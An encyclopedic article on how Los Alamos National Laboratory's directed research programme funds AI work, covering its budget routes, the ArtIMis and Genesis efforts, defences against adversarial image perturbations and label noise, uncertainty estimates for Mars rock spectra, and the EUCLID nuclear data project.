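# Artificial intelligence research funded by Laboratory Directed Research and Development at Los Alamos National Laboratory

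## How Los Alamos funds its own research and made AI a priority

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in northern New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons and does a wide range of other research for the United States government. It began as part of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A contractor, Triad National Security, now runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy in charge of the weapons stockpile. Most of the laboratory's budget is for assigned tasks, but through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the laboratory sets aside five to six percent of its operating budget for research it chooses itself.

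Congress created LDRD for the department's laboratories in 1991, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY24 Annual Progress Report*. The programme funds high-risk research and has three official objectives, which are technical vitality (keeping the laboratory's science strong), mission agility (having the right skills on hand when a new security problem turns up) and workforce development (recruiting and keeping good people). In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, 439 of the laboratory's 701 postdoctoral researchers charged at least a tenth of their time to LDRD, according to its *FY25 Annual Progress Report*. NNSA oversees the programme and requires each of its laboratories to submit a yearly account with a short summary of every funded project, according to the Los Alamos *Annual Reports* page.

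### From proposal to project

The funding route depends on who proposes the research. In Exploratory Research (ER), technical staff propose projects in ten technical categories. A winning team gets about $350,000 a year for three years. A one-year "seedling" version, at about $150,000, tests the least certain part of a new idea before anyone commits to the rest.

Directed Research (DR) funds projects that fit the laboratory's strategic priorities. The laboratory groups its science into six "capability pillars", such as materials or information science. A team for each pillar takes guidance from senior leaders, consults staff and sets priorities for the coming year, which the laboratory publishes in its Strategic Investment Plan. Researchers then compete for projects worth about $2 million a year for three years.

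Senior leaders champion each Director's Initiative (DI) project and work with the LDRD office and two deputy directors to choose its topic and leader. The office then invites a written proposal. Reviewers outside the leadership check that the plan supports LDRD's objectives and that the research approach is sound, but they do not rank it against other proposals. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this review as "non-competitive", which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same report that all 442 of the year's projects came through "highly competitive" review.

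Four smaller components pay for applied work, early-career staff, postdoctoral fellows and the laboratory's research centres.

### More money for projects that leaders choose

The balance between these routes shifted noticeably between the two latest reported years. The averages below are each component's cost divided by its number of projects.

| Component | Fiscal 2024 | Average | Fiscal 2025 | Average |
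|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 59 projects, $103.6M (44%) | $1.8M | 46 projects, $81M (36%) | $1.8M |
| ER | 201 projects, $59.2M (25%) | $0.3M | 193 projects, $57M (25%) | $0.3M |
| DI | 28 projects, $32.8M (14%) | $1.2M | 19 projects, $49M (22%) | $2.6M |
| Four smaller components | 188 projects, $37.1M (16%) | $0.2M | 184 projects, $40M (18%) | $0.2M |
| All LDRD | 476 projects, $233M | $0.5M | 442 projects, $227M | $0.5M |

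DI's growth came out of the share for DR, the component in which large projects compete with each other. DR and DI together received 58 percent of the money in both years, and ER, which funds small staff proposals, kept its quarter. DI spending rose by half while the number of DI projects fell by a third, and the average DI project is now bigger than the average DR project.

Laura Stonehill, who directed the programme in fiscal 2024, said in that year's report that the expansion was meant to give more institutional support to the laboratory's near-term priorities. These include its Signature Institutional Commitments, a short list of topics to which leaders steer money and staff.

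DI reviewers can catch a bad plan, but they don't help decide whether a project deserves the money more than its rivals do, as reviewers in an open competition would. Senior leaders have already compared the project with other uses of the same $2.6 million before the reviewers see the proposal.

Los Alamos National Laboratory argued for open competition in its FY24 report, writing that LDRD "creates a free market for ideas" among its best researchers, and it still calls ER its most important channel for bottom-up creativity. Leaders know what the mission needs this year, but they are less able to predict which unusual proposal from a theorist will matter in ten years. However, a $350,000 proposal can't support an effort that needs people from a dozen divisions, and a yearly planning cycle is slow for a field like AI. The tradeoff is hard to judge from outside because the annual reports describe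 only the projects that won funding.

Leaders have chosen AI as one of the subjects to fund this way. The FY24 report features project 20230771DI, which built machine-learning tools that scale up to the laboratory's supercomputers. The FY25 report features project 20250639DI, which tests AI systems and assesses their risks in high-consequence work.

### Machine learning before it was a priority

Los Alamos had used machine learning for years by then. *The Mind in the Machine* (Hutterer 2022), an article in the laboratory's magazine, surveyed work on matching technical drawings, simulating molecules and predicting when supercomputer jobs would crash. Much of this work relied on neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers ("weights") and adds another (a "bias"). To train one, researchers feed in examples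 with known answers (the training data), measure how far the output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. They hold back other examples (the test data) to check whether the network has learned something general or has only memorised the training data.

Hutterer compares memorising to learning colleagues' names while each of them wears the same shirt every day. Someone who learns to identify Bob by his red shirt will fail to recognise him when he wears green. Testing with pictures from the same week would not reveal the mistake, because it appears only when the data in use differ from the training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Los Alamos is especially exposed to it because its datasets are often small and specialised, and an expert has to label each example by hand.

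A surrogate model is a fast approximation to a slow simulation. Earl Lawrence, a statistician at the laboratory, built one between 2006 and 2008 and named it the Cosmic Emu. Cosmologists had simulated 37 versions of the universe, each with different physical settings, which had taken a supercomputer a year. Lawrence (2025) recalls in *Can a single AI model advance any field of science?* that he fitted a statistical model to predict the results directly from the settings, so that anyone with a laptop could get thousands of predictions in seconds. But the Emu had no information about what happened inside a simulation, and it worked for only one problem.

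Foundation models are meant to overcome that second limit. Developers train a large model on broad data with a generic task, such as predicting the next word, and then adapt it to many specific jobs using much less data. A scientific foundation model would instead predict the next step of a simulation. Lawrence argues that a model trained on enough varied simulations should learn some of the physics that governs them.

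### From workshops to ArtIMis

The push for a large programme came partly from the Energy Department. In 2019 it held a series of conferences on AI for scientists from all its laboratories, and Lawrence helped run the first. The pandemic then stalled the effort. More than 1,200 scientists attended a second round in 2022, which led to a 206-page report urging the department to invest on a large scale. Jason Pruet, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, and a counterpart at Argonne National Laboratory argued for the investment before Congress and the department's leaders.

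By Lawrence's account, industry's work in 2023 mattered at least as much. Microsoft had released a climate model that forecast weather well, and Google had used deep learning to propose more than two million new inorganic crystals. He writes that the national laboratories should have been doing such work. Lawrence had been a sceptic who regarded machine learning as statistics under a new name, so he is a fairly good witness to how quickly opinion changed.

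In the autumn of 2023, the laboratory's leaders asked a handful of experienced researchers for white papers on how Los Alamos could build AI for science. Near the end of the year, they made AI a Signature Institutional Commitment. The laboratory's *Signature Institutional Commitment* describes a fairly modest plan to fine-tune general-purpose foundation models on the laboratory's own data in two challenge areas and run experiments to check the results and fill gaps. The candidate areas were nuclear security, biology, materials and manufacturing, and climate.

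Pruet recruited Lawrence to lead the work. Lawrence first named the project Science fAIr, then, under some pressure, renamed it Artificial Intelligence for Mission, or ArtIMis. It had 100 researchers from more than 12 divisions. Lawrence described it as a three-year project that was six months old around the time of the October 2024 Nobel Prizes, which suggests that it began in spring 2024 and was planned to end in 2027.

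ArtIMis began with two lines of work. The first was to build foundation models for the laboratory's science, with pilot projects in biosecurity, how materials fracture, and "multi-physics" (systems in which several physical processes interact). The second was to use AI to design experiments, automate laboratory work and control manufacturing. Other teams took on data management, benchmarks and risk. Lawrence wrote of the central idea that "we don't know if it'll work", and listed reliability and the amount of data needed as open questions.

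Two years later, the project was about the same size, but its teams had changed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos scientists team up to advance the Lab's AI mission* (2026) reports nearly 100 staff. Three teams build capabilities (agents, foundation models, and testing and evaluation), and four apply them to multi-physics, fractures, chemical separation and materials discovery. Biosecurity is no longer among the application teams. Agents, software that plans and carries out research tasks with little supervision, have become central to the project.

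### Why the laboratory did not leave AI to industry

The argument in 2022 for funding AI research at Los Alamos was that technology companies were unlikely to solve the laboratory's problems in the course of their own work. Companies worked on advertising, virtual assistants and self-driving cars, while Los Alamos worked on nuclear non-proliferation and the reliability of the arsenal, where errors have far worse consequences and the standard of performance has to be stricter.

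That argument was somewhat weaker by late 2023, because the crystals and the climate model were the kind of science the laboratory does. Lawrence therefore focuses on control, arguing that without investment the government risked ceding the ground "to industry and adversaries", and questioning how far anyone could trust such models with classified data. Pruet, the office's director, goes further in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), comparing AI to the particle accelerators that the government paid for after the Second World War because no university could afford them. Pruet concedes that private companies could build the new machines and let everyone share the benefits, but says that might produce "a very different country".

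In the same interview, Pruet called partnership with industry the only possible path because the companies are so far ahead. The laboratory has acted on this view. Its director, Thom Mason, told a town hall in December 2025 that it was moving its Venado supercomputer to a classified environment and deploying OpenAI's models there (Laskey, *At LANL AI Is The Future*). The claim that industry will not solve the laboratory's problems for it is therefore narrower now, because industry supplies much of the general reasoning ability. The laboratory can add data that no company holds, experiments to check the answers, and a secure place to run the models.

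### AI Reasoning and the Genesis Mission

The laboratory's plan for fiscal 2026 makes that division of labour explicit. The plan is part of the Laboratory Agenda, which the leadership team revises every year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) explained that the agenda guides decisions from institutional investments down to individual performance goals. One of the five institutional goals for fiscal 2026 was "AI Reasoning". Under this goal, the laboratory would combine companies' reasoning models with its own foundation models, "thinking" agents that analyse information, and "action" agents that write code, run simulations or design experiments. Staff across the laboratory were to have access to a prototype.

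The goal also called for enough progress by June 2026 to position the laboratory for AI funding from NNSA. Internal funding of this kind is meant to support an idea until a sponsor takes over.

By then a much larger sponsor had appeared, the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department to speed up research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the laboratory declared its support in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Mason told the December town hall that the aim was to double the productivity of the department's research spending within five years, and of the whole country's within ten. Lawrence now also leads NNSA's work on models for Genesis. He has said that connecting ArtIMis models to the project's agent software, URSA, involves the same steps as opening them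 to other laboratories, so ArtIMis would serve as a trial run for the national system.

On 22 July 2026 the department chose seven Los Alamos projects for Genesis funding, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). They were a small part of the round, which DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) put at 278 projects. Their selection does not establish that earlier LDRD work won the awards. Scoles (2026) argued in *Genesis is sold as AI for science* that the programme's first public challenges point towards nuclear weapons. At Los Alamos, science and weapons work were never separate. The laboratory's August factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), lists weapons work alongside medicine and materials,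 and includes a request for money to evaluate AI's reliability, safety and security.

The most visible change since then is in vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes some of the confusion this caused. By early December Los Alamos National Laboratory had renamed its AI page *Super Intelligence*, and the page referred to "SI technologies such as machine learning". It still included the Signature Institutional Commitment, but without the promise of two challenge areas. The new term does not mean that the laboratory has systems beyond human ability.

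### What LDRD spends on AI, and what it gets credit for

The laboratory's total investment in AI rose from $20 million in 2016 to more than $155 million in 2024, according to a chart in Lawrence's article. LDRD probably did not fund all of this, since it cost $233 million in fiscal 2024 and also paid for research on lightning, corrosion, forensic DNA and many other subjects. Other budgets also pay for AI work, such as the machine learning that Lawrence previously led for the laboratory's Advanced Simulation and Computing division.

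There appears to be no public figure for LDRD's own spending on AI. The annual reports divide the money by component and by mission, but the mission figures add up to far more than the budget because one project can count towards several missions. A reader could estimate the spending from the project summaries and the typical sums for DR and ER, but the result would depend heavily on what counts as AI. EUCLID, for example, was a nuclear data project that used machine learning to find errors and design an experiment.

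Results are only slightly easier to trace than money. The laboratory says that an accomplishment has "LDRD roots" if at least one LDRD project was necessary for it to exist. By its count, 830 of 2,157 peer-reviewed publications in fiscal 2025 (38 percent) had LDRD roots, as did 86 of 187 software copyrights and 9 of 31 patents. These shares are far larger than LDRD's five or six percent of the budget, but much of the remaining budget pays for work that nobody expects to yield papers, such as producing weapon components and running facilities. A fair comparison would be with the laboratory's other research money, but the reports do not include one.

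The test is also hard to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the project. The LDRD office conducts interviews to determine this for R&D 100 Awards, an annual prize for new technology. The standard for publications seems looser. The FY24 report counted papers to which LDRD "made a substantial contribution", while the FY25 report counts papers that "would not exist" without it. The FY25 test should be much stricter, yet both reports give identical numbers for 2021, 2022 and 2023.

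Even a careful count gives a project that supplied one early idea the same credit as one that did all the work, and it omits projects that led nowhere. Small numbers also vary widely, and the share of patents fell from 54 percent to 29 percent in a single year. Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges that research success is difficult to measure numerically, and it relies on "success stories" for mission agility, the objective AI would most naturally fall under. These stories can show how an idea moved from a small project to a working tool, but not how often that happens. For any single AI result, the paper's acknowledgements are better evidence, because authors name the project that funded the work there.

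## Making models robust to disturbed and manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to an input x that the model classifies correctly, then submits x + δ. The size of the disturbance may not exceed a small limit ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For pictures, this size is usually the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift each value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person generally won't notice.

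Distribution shift usually happens by accident, but an attacker deliberately searches for the perturbation δ that does the most harm. High accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore not enough for non-proliferation work, where the people under observation may have good reason to mislead the observer. Manish Bhattarai, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that attackers could use such weaknesses to spread deceptive content that passes for a model's genuine output.

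### Why small changes fool a network

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) reported an early LDRD result on this problem in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They credit project 20210043DR with supporting their research. That number appears to belong to "Uncertainty Quantification for Robust Machine Learning", led by Diane Oyen, a machine-learning researcher at the laboratory.

They built on a 2019 proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit features that help a network to classify. A feature here is a number f(x) that the network computes in its second-to-last layer. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to point towards the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for every input. A non-robust feature is useful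 but fails this second test.

It was unclear what non-robust features respond to. They might respond to artefacts, which are faint patterns that accompany dogs in one dataset by coincidence, or to small parts of what a person sees, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer and colleagues call the second kind "entangled" with robust features, and they designed an experiment to test whether networks learn them.

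The researchers first trained a network that could use only non-robust features. They gave each training image a random new label, then altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that label. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". Only the non-robust features match the new label, so a new network trained on these pictures has little else to learn from.

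They then built test images in which only robust features carried information. To do this, they first produced a robust network by adversarial training. Each step of this training finds the most damaging δ for each image and teaches the network to answer correctly despite it. For every test image, they then adjusted an unrelated picture until the robust network's features for it matched those for the test image.

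On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the first network scored 21 to 23 percent on the test sets made with robust networks. If non-robust features were only artefacts, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10 percent. Some robust information might have leaked into its training data, so Springer and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the robust features systematically pointed to the wrong class. That network scored 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 percent on a nine-class set of larger images, where chance is 11 percent. The CIFAR-10 scores are only slightly above chance, but without entanglement they should have been below it.

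They conclude that at least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns as robust ones, though others may still be artefacts. Cleaning the artefacts out of a dataset therefore looks less promising as a simple remedy, because it would not remove the non-robust features that are part of the real object.

The experiments also suggested that different networks tend to learn the same robust features. Adversarial examples designed against a slightly robust network fooled other networks more often than examples designed against a standard one, especially when they were meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks in this way, keeping a model secret only partly protects it.

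### When the training labels are wrong

Wrong labels in the training data can also disturb a model. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) examines when such errors matter. All four researchers worked at Los Alamos, but LDRD funding for the study is unconfirmed.

Networks can tolerate a surprising number of random errors. Suppose there are c classes, a fraction q of the labels is wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely. If the true probability of a class for some input is m, its probability in the mislabelled data becomes

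m × (1 − cq/(c − 1)) + q/(c − 1).

Every class's probability undergoes the same linear change, so the most probable class remains so as long as the bracketed term is positive. The threshold is q = (c − 1)/c, or 90 percent wrong labels for ten classes. This assumes a classifier that has learned the probabilities exactly. If all the errors in each class go to one particular wrong class, the threshold drops to 50 percent.

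Labeling errors that depend on the input can do damage at much lower error rates, because they can concentrate in one region and move the boundary between classes there. In simulated data, Oyen and colleagues found that the worst pattern of these errors significantly lowered accuracy with only 10 or 20 percent of labels wrong. In that pattern, the errors fall on the examples furthest from a boundary, which are the easiest to classify. Experts who label data by hand are more likely to mislabel ambiguous examples, so the worst case looks more like tampering or a faulty instrument than honest error.

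Results on real images were less consistent. When 40 percent of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, with errors spread over two wrong classes, a training method called MixUp reached 86 percent accuracy if the errors depended only on the class and 78 percent if they depended on the image's appearance. When 60 percent were wrong, with errors limited to a single wrong class, appearance-dependent errors did less harm than class-dependent ones.

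### LoRID: cleaning an input before classification

In the Springer experiments, adversarial training cut a network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.1 to 86.5 percent. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove δ from the input before classification. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues developed a purification method called Low-Rank Iterative Diffusion (LoRID) under LDRD project 20230287ER and described it in a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference.

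The full method begins with tensor factorization. A tensor is an array of numbers with several dimensions, and factorization approximates it with a smaller core tensor and a few matrices. For CIFAR-10, the researchers cut each of 50,000 images into 81 overlapping patches and stacked all the patches into one tensor. Factorizing it gave them a compact set of common visual patterns. LoRID describes a new image using only those patterns, then rebuilds the image from that description. The description has about 31 percent as many numbers as the patches, and much of δ should be lost because it does not fit the patterns.

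LoRID next uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. LoRID adds noise to the image for a small number of steps, enough to blur some of the attacker's disturbance, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. LoRID repeats this process, typically 10 to 40 times, and passes the result to the classifier.

Earlier methods mostly used one long round, which makes the amount of noise hard to choose. Too little leaves δ in the picture, while too much also removes the picture's content, so the model may rebuild a different object.

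Several short rounds can damage the image less than one long round with the same total number of steps, because the early steps add very little noise and short rounds never reach the later ones, which add much more. For an idealised signal with a bell-curve distribution and a variance of 1, even a perfect denoiser leaves an average squared error of 1 − a, where a is the share of the original signal that remains after the noise steps. With the standard schedule of 1,000 noise steps, one round of 600 steps leaves an error of about 0.97, so almost nothing of the original survives. A round of 60 steps leaves an error of only about 0.04, and ten of those add up to at most 0.40, plus whatever errors the real denoiser makes. This calculation would show no advantage if every step added noise in the same proportion.

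The calculation covers damage to the picture but does not prove that the attacker's disturbance, δ, has been removed. The theorem behind it includes the full size of δ as a separate term. Another theorem in the paper shows that adding noise never makes clean and attacked images easier to tell apart as groups, but it does not show how quickly they become alike. Experiments are needed to determine whether the classifier recovers.

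Zollicoffer and colleagues tested LoRID on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the much larger ImageNet collection, and CelebA-HQ portraits, which a classifier checked for eyeglasses. The attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier in "grey-box" tests, and knows both in "white-box" tests. The CIFAR-10 attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong methods.

| Test | LoRID, ordinary accuracy | LoRID, accuracy under attack | Best baseline under attack |
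|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, grey-box, ε = 8/255 | 90.4% | 88.4% | 65.2% (adversarial training) |
| CIFAR-10, white-box, ε = 8/255 | 84.2% | 59.1% | 46.9% (earlier purifier) |
| ImageNet, white-box, ε = 4/255 | 74.0% | 56.5% | 44.4% (earlier purifier) |
| CelebA-HQ eyeglasses, grey-box, ε = 16/255 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 90.6% (earlier purifier) |

The 88.4 percent figure is the least useful in the table for a security laboratory, although it is the most impressive. LoRID's white-box score of 59.1 percent is a fairer comparison with adversarial training, because an adversarially trained classifier has no separate purifier to hide and an attacker who knows the classifier knows the whole defence. That score is lower than adversarial training's 65.2 percent, but with a larger classifier the two approaches were about level, at 66.4 and 66.6 percent. The white-box tests used only 512 images, so each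 LoRID score has a margin of error of about four points. The paper's opening summary gives the 59.1 percent result as 54.1, though the gain of 12.26 points reported in the text fits the higher number.

LoRID clearly improved on earlier purifiers and ran 2.3 times as fast as a leading one on CIFAR-10. None of the LoRID results in the table used tensor factorization, which often required too much computation for large datasets. Adding factorization made almost no difference at ε = 8/255. At a much stronger disturbance of ε = 32/255, it raised grey-box accuracy from 69.9 to 78.0 percent, although the number of diffusion rounds also differed between those runs.

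Zollicoffer and colleagues report in an appendix that setting the length and number of rounds to maximize accuracy on clean images made the system less robust to attack.

Purification defences have often looked stronger in early tests than in later ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe work from 2023 and 2024 in which other researchers used more effective attacks on earlier purifiers and significantly lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell partly because some of the original tests had used weaker attacks than their designers realised. LoRID's CIFAR-10 tests avoided a known source of this error, but an exact attack on ImageNet needed too much memory, so the researchers used an approximation. LoRID's true white-box accuracy on ImageNet could therefore be lower than 56.5 percent.

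In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) report more encouraging results from a broader test. They found diffusion purification effective against distortions ranging from coarse patterns to fine detail, but they did not test LoRID itself.

### Detecting manipulated images and text

A defender may also aim only to detect that something is wrong with an input. In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) developed a detector for models that handle pictures and text together. LDRD funded the work through a postdoctoral award, 20240868PRD3, and the same small staff-proposed project that supported LoRID.

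The detector works with models such as CLIP and BLIP, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of matching images and texts close together, so the model can classify a picture by finding the nearest label. An attack on the image moves its embedding towards the wrong label.

Vu and colleagues expected attacked images to land near the wrong label without fitting neatly into the surrounding cluster of genuine images. They measured this with persistent homology, a mathematical method for describing the shape of a cloud of points. The method joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. Each cluster or loop has a "birth" distance b, at which it appears, and a "death" distance d, at which it merges or fills in.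 Total persistence is the sum of (d − b)^α over all these features, where α is a chosen power. For clusters with α = 1, it equals the length of the shortest network of lines joining all the points, so a more scattered cloud scores higher.

The researchers compared this score for image embeddings with the score for text embeddings, then replaced clean images with attacked ones a few at a time. The gap between the two scores grew steadily in nearly all their experiments. With a simple one-step attack, however, it peaked partway and then fell. A second measure of shape also changed steadily, but it rose for some model and dataset combinations and fell for others. Simulations supported the scattering explanation for clusters, though they assumed the scattering in order to show its effect.

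To make a detector, Vu and colleagues calculated how much each image contributed to the gap and added this to SAMMD, an existing statistical test of whether two groups of data come from the same source. They compared groups of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, using another 1,000 or 3,000 images as a reference, and set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

On CIFAR-10, SAMMD already detected almost every attack, which left little to improve. On ImageNet under the common PGD attack, the version with total persistence gained between 1.5 and 16.7 percentage points with ε = 1/255, depending on the model. With ε = 4/255, it gained 14.3 and 8.2 points on two CLIP models and nothing on two BLIP models, where both tests were already perfect. Each test ran 100 times, so the smallest gains could be chance. The version with the second measure performed only about as well as existing methods.

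Los Alamos National Laboratory says that the approach "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses", but this is too strong, because the results include several ties. The detector classifies groups of inputs, and the tests compared clean groups with fully attacked ones. One bad image among 50 good ones would be much harder to detect. None of the image attacks was designed to evade the detector. Bhattarai, Vu and Zollicoffer (2025) publicly released the code in December, with LDRD as the sponsor, so others can run tougher tests.

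### From photographs to scientific data

Scientific models very probably have the same general weakness, though the percentages are much less likely to apply to them. The argument about brittle features doesn't depend on photographs, and a network trained on sensor readings or simulations will also use whatever patterns help it predict.

The limit ε is one reason. For a photograph, a change of 8/255 is acceptable because people don't see it. The same three percent change in a pressure reading might be ordinary instrument error, or it might describe a physically impossible state. A useful test for a scientific model would base its limit on the instrument or the physics. It would also need a different definition of failure, since a surrogate model predicts a quantity rather than a label. How much the prediction may change depends on the error the user can accept and on whether the model's error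 bars reflect the change.

Purification uses a diffusion model to rebuild an input so that it resembles the model's training data. This is harmless for common images, such as pictures of dogs, but in scientific data it could remove an unusual detail along with the noise, and that detail may be a discovery or a sign of a hidden test or a failing part. This is more likely with small, specialised datasets because they contain few rare events for the model to learn from. Such datasets may also lack the thousands of clean examples that the topological detector used as a reference. The detector also tests inputs in groups, so it does not suit an experiment that produces one measurement at a time.

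## Measuring uncertainty and explaining what models learn

Uncertainty quantification is meant to give answers a realistic margin of error, so that wrong ones do less harm. It was apparently also a theme of project 20210043DR, which funded the experiments on non-robust features.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If an instrument gives two slightly different readings of the same rock, no model can predict both exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from doubt about the model. When the training set is small, many different settings of a network's weights fit it about equally well, but their predictions may differ for a rock unlike any in the set. Training on more rocks of that kind would bring the predictions closer together but would not make the instrument less noisy. Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart helps a laboratory decide whether to spend money on new samples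 or a better instrument.

### Scoring a margin of error

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Coverage is the share of test cases in which it does. High coverage is easy to get by making the intervals enormous, so researchers also look at interval width. The interval score combines the two:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside)

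Here l and u are the lower and upper ends, and α is the permitted share of misses, which is 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 52, the interval from 40 to 50 is 10 wide and misses by 2, so it scores 10 + 40 × 2 = 90. The wider interval from 38 to 54 contains the value, so its score is just its width, 16.

The factor 2/α gives people a reason to report the range they really believe. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point, and it saves 40 points each time the true value lies beyond the new end. Raising it therefore helps only while more than one true value in 40, or 2.5 percent, lies above the interval. The same holds for extending the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5 percent of true values in total.

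### Rock spectra from Mars

ChemCam, an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover, fires a laser at a rock and records the light from the plasma this creates. Each element emits light at its own wavelengths, so the spectrum shows which elements the rock contains. *Beyond Accuracy* (Klein, Hinds and colleagues, 2025), funded by LDRD projects 20230469ECR and 20240065DR, compared three ways of estimating the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions from these spectra.

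The network takes in 5,605 wavelengths and predicts the share of a rock's weight made up by each of nine oxides. The researchers trained it on laboratory spectra from 375 rock samples of known composition, used another 47 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 48 more. They had about 225 spectra of each sample and kept each sample's spectra in a single group, so the network could not do well on the test by recognising rocks from its training data. They also had 253 spectra from Mars.

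All three methods try to estimate which weights remain plausible given the training data, because an exact calculation is impractical for a neural network. A deep ensemble trains the same network many times from different random starting weights, and the spread of the predictions gives the epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation trains one network, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their final values, and centres a bell curve on those values that is narrower where the fit worsens faster. Klein and colleagues did this only for the last layer. Variational Bayes gives every weight its own bell curve and adjusts the centre and width of each curve during training.

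The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points of weight) and the coverage of the 95 percent intervals.

| Oxide of | Error, ensemble | Error, Laplace | Error, variational | Coverage, ensemble | Coverage, Laplace | Coverage, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 6.11 | 5.95 | 6.78 | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Titanium | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
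| Aluminium | 2.89 | 2.71 | 3.51 | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Iron | 2.30 | 2.58 | 3.08 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Manganese | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Magnesium | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Calcium | 1.75 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Sodium | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Potassium | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 98% | 87% | 80% |
| Average | 1.82 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 99% | 96% | 95% |

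The ensemble had the lowest error on five of the nine oxides. The paper reports six, but variational Bayes had a slightly lower error on titanium. Average coverage can mislead. Variational Bayes met its 95 percent coverage target on average, but its potassium intervals missed one in five true values. Its interval score for potassium was 10.0, worse than 7.2 for Laplace and 2.8 for the ensemble.

The interval scores averaged over all the oxides were closer together, at 5.6 for the ensemble, 6.2 for Laplace and 6.7 for variational Bayes. The ensemble had the widest intervals, and its 99 percent coverage means they were wider than necessary.

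The published widths seem inconsistent with the errors. For silicon, the ensemble's typical error is 6.1 points and its average interval is 12.8 points wide, or 6.4 points on either side of the prediction. If the errors followed a bell curve, these intervals would contain about 70 percent of true values, not 96 percent. The published figures may be half-widths, in which case the ensemble's lead in the average score could be smaller than it appears.

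The stronger evidence for ensembles is that their epistemic uncertainty tended to be higher for the rocks they predicted badly. Its share of the total uncertainty also rose most on the data from Mars, though by different amounts for different oxides. The Laplace approximation produced almost no epistemic uncertainty, even on the Martian spectra, and variational Bayes produced some, but roughly the same amount for every rock. Under distribution shift, the ensemble's estimates are much more useful than a constant margin because scientists can use them to tell which readings to doubt.

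Nobody can check whether the ensemble's uncertainty on Mars rose by the right amount, because the true compositions of the Martian rocks are generally unknown. The researchers also discarded 19 of the ensemble's 30 networks because they predicted a constant value with a very large noise estimate. Dropping them was reasonable, but anyone who copies the method will need a similar filter. Of the other two methods, the Laplace calculation was numerically unstable and variational Bayes was sensitive to its settings, so better versions of either might narrow the gap.

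### EUCLID and the search for suspect nuclear data

EUCLID (Experiments Underpinned by Computational Learning for Improvements in Nuclear Data) was a three-year DR project (20210021DR) that aimed to identify where errors come from, which a margin of error doesn't show. It is the laboratory's fullest example of interpretability methods leading to a physical experiment.

Nuclear data give the probability, at each energy, that a neutron meeting an atomic nucleus will split it, bounce off or be absorbed. Scientists collect these values in libraries for use in simulations of reactors, stars and weapons. "Differential" experiments measure one such quantity at a time, usually to within 1 percent at best. "Integral" experiments measure the combined effect of thousands of values, sometimes to within 0.05 percent. Many of these are criticality experiments, which bring nuclear material to the point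 where a chain reaction just sustains itself.

A library can match an integral experiment even when its data are wrong, because the errors can cancel. For example, if it makes fission slightly too likely, an offsetting error in scattering can still produce the right simulation result. The same data may then give wrong results for a system where the errors don't cancel. *EUCLID* (2023), an overview of the project, describes its purpose as finding and reducing these "compensating errors." *EUCLID Project Summary* (Hutchinson, Neudecker and Little, 2024) showed that an American and a European library predict Jezebel, a standard plutonium experiment, equally well, even though the contributions from individual reactions differ drastically.

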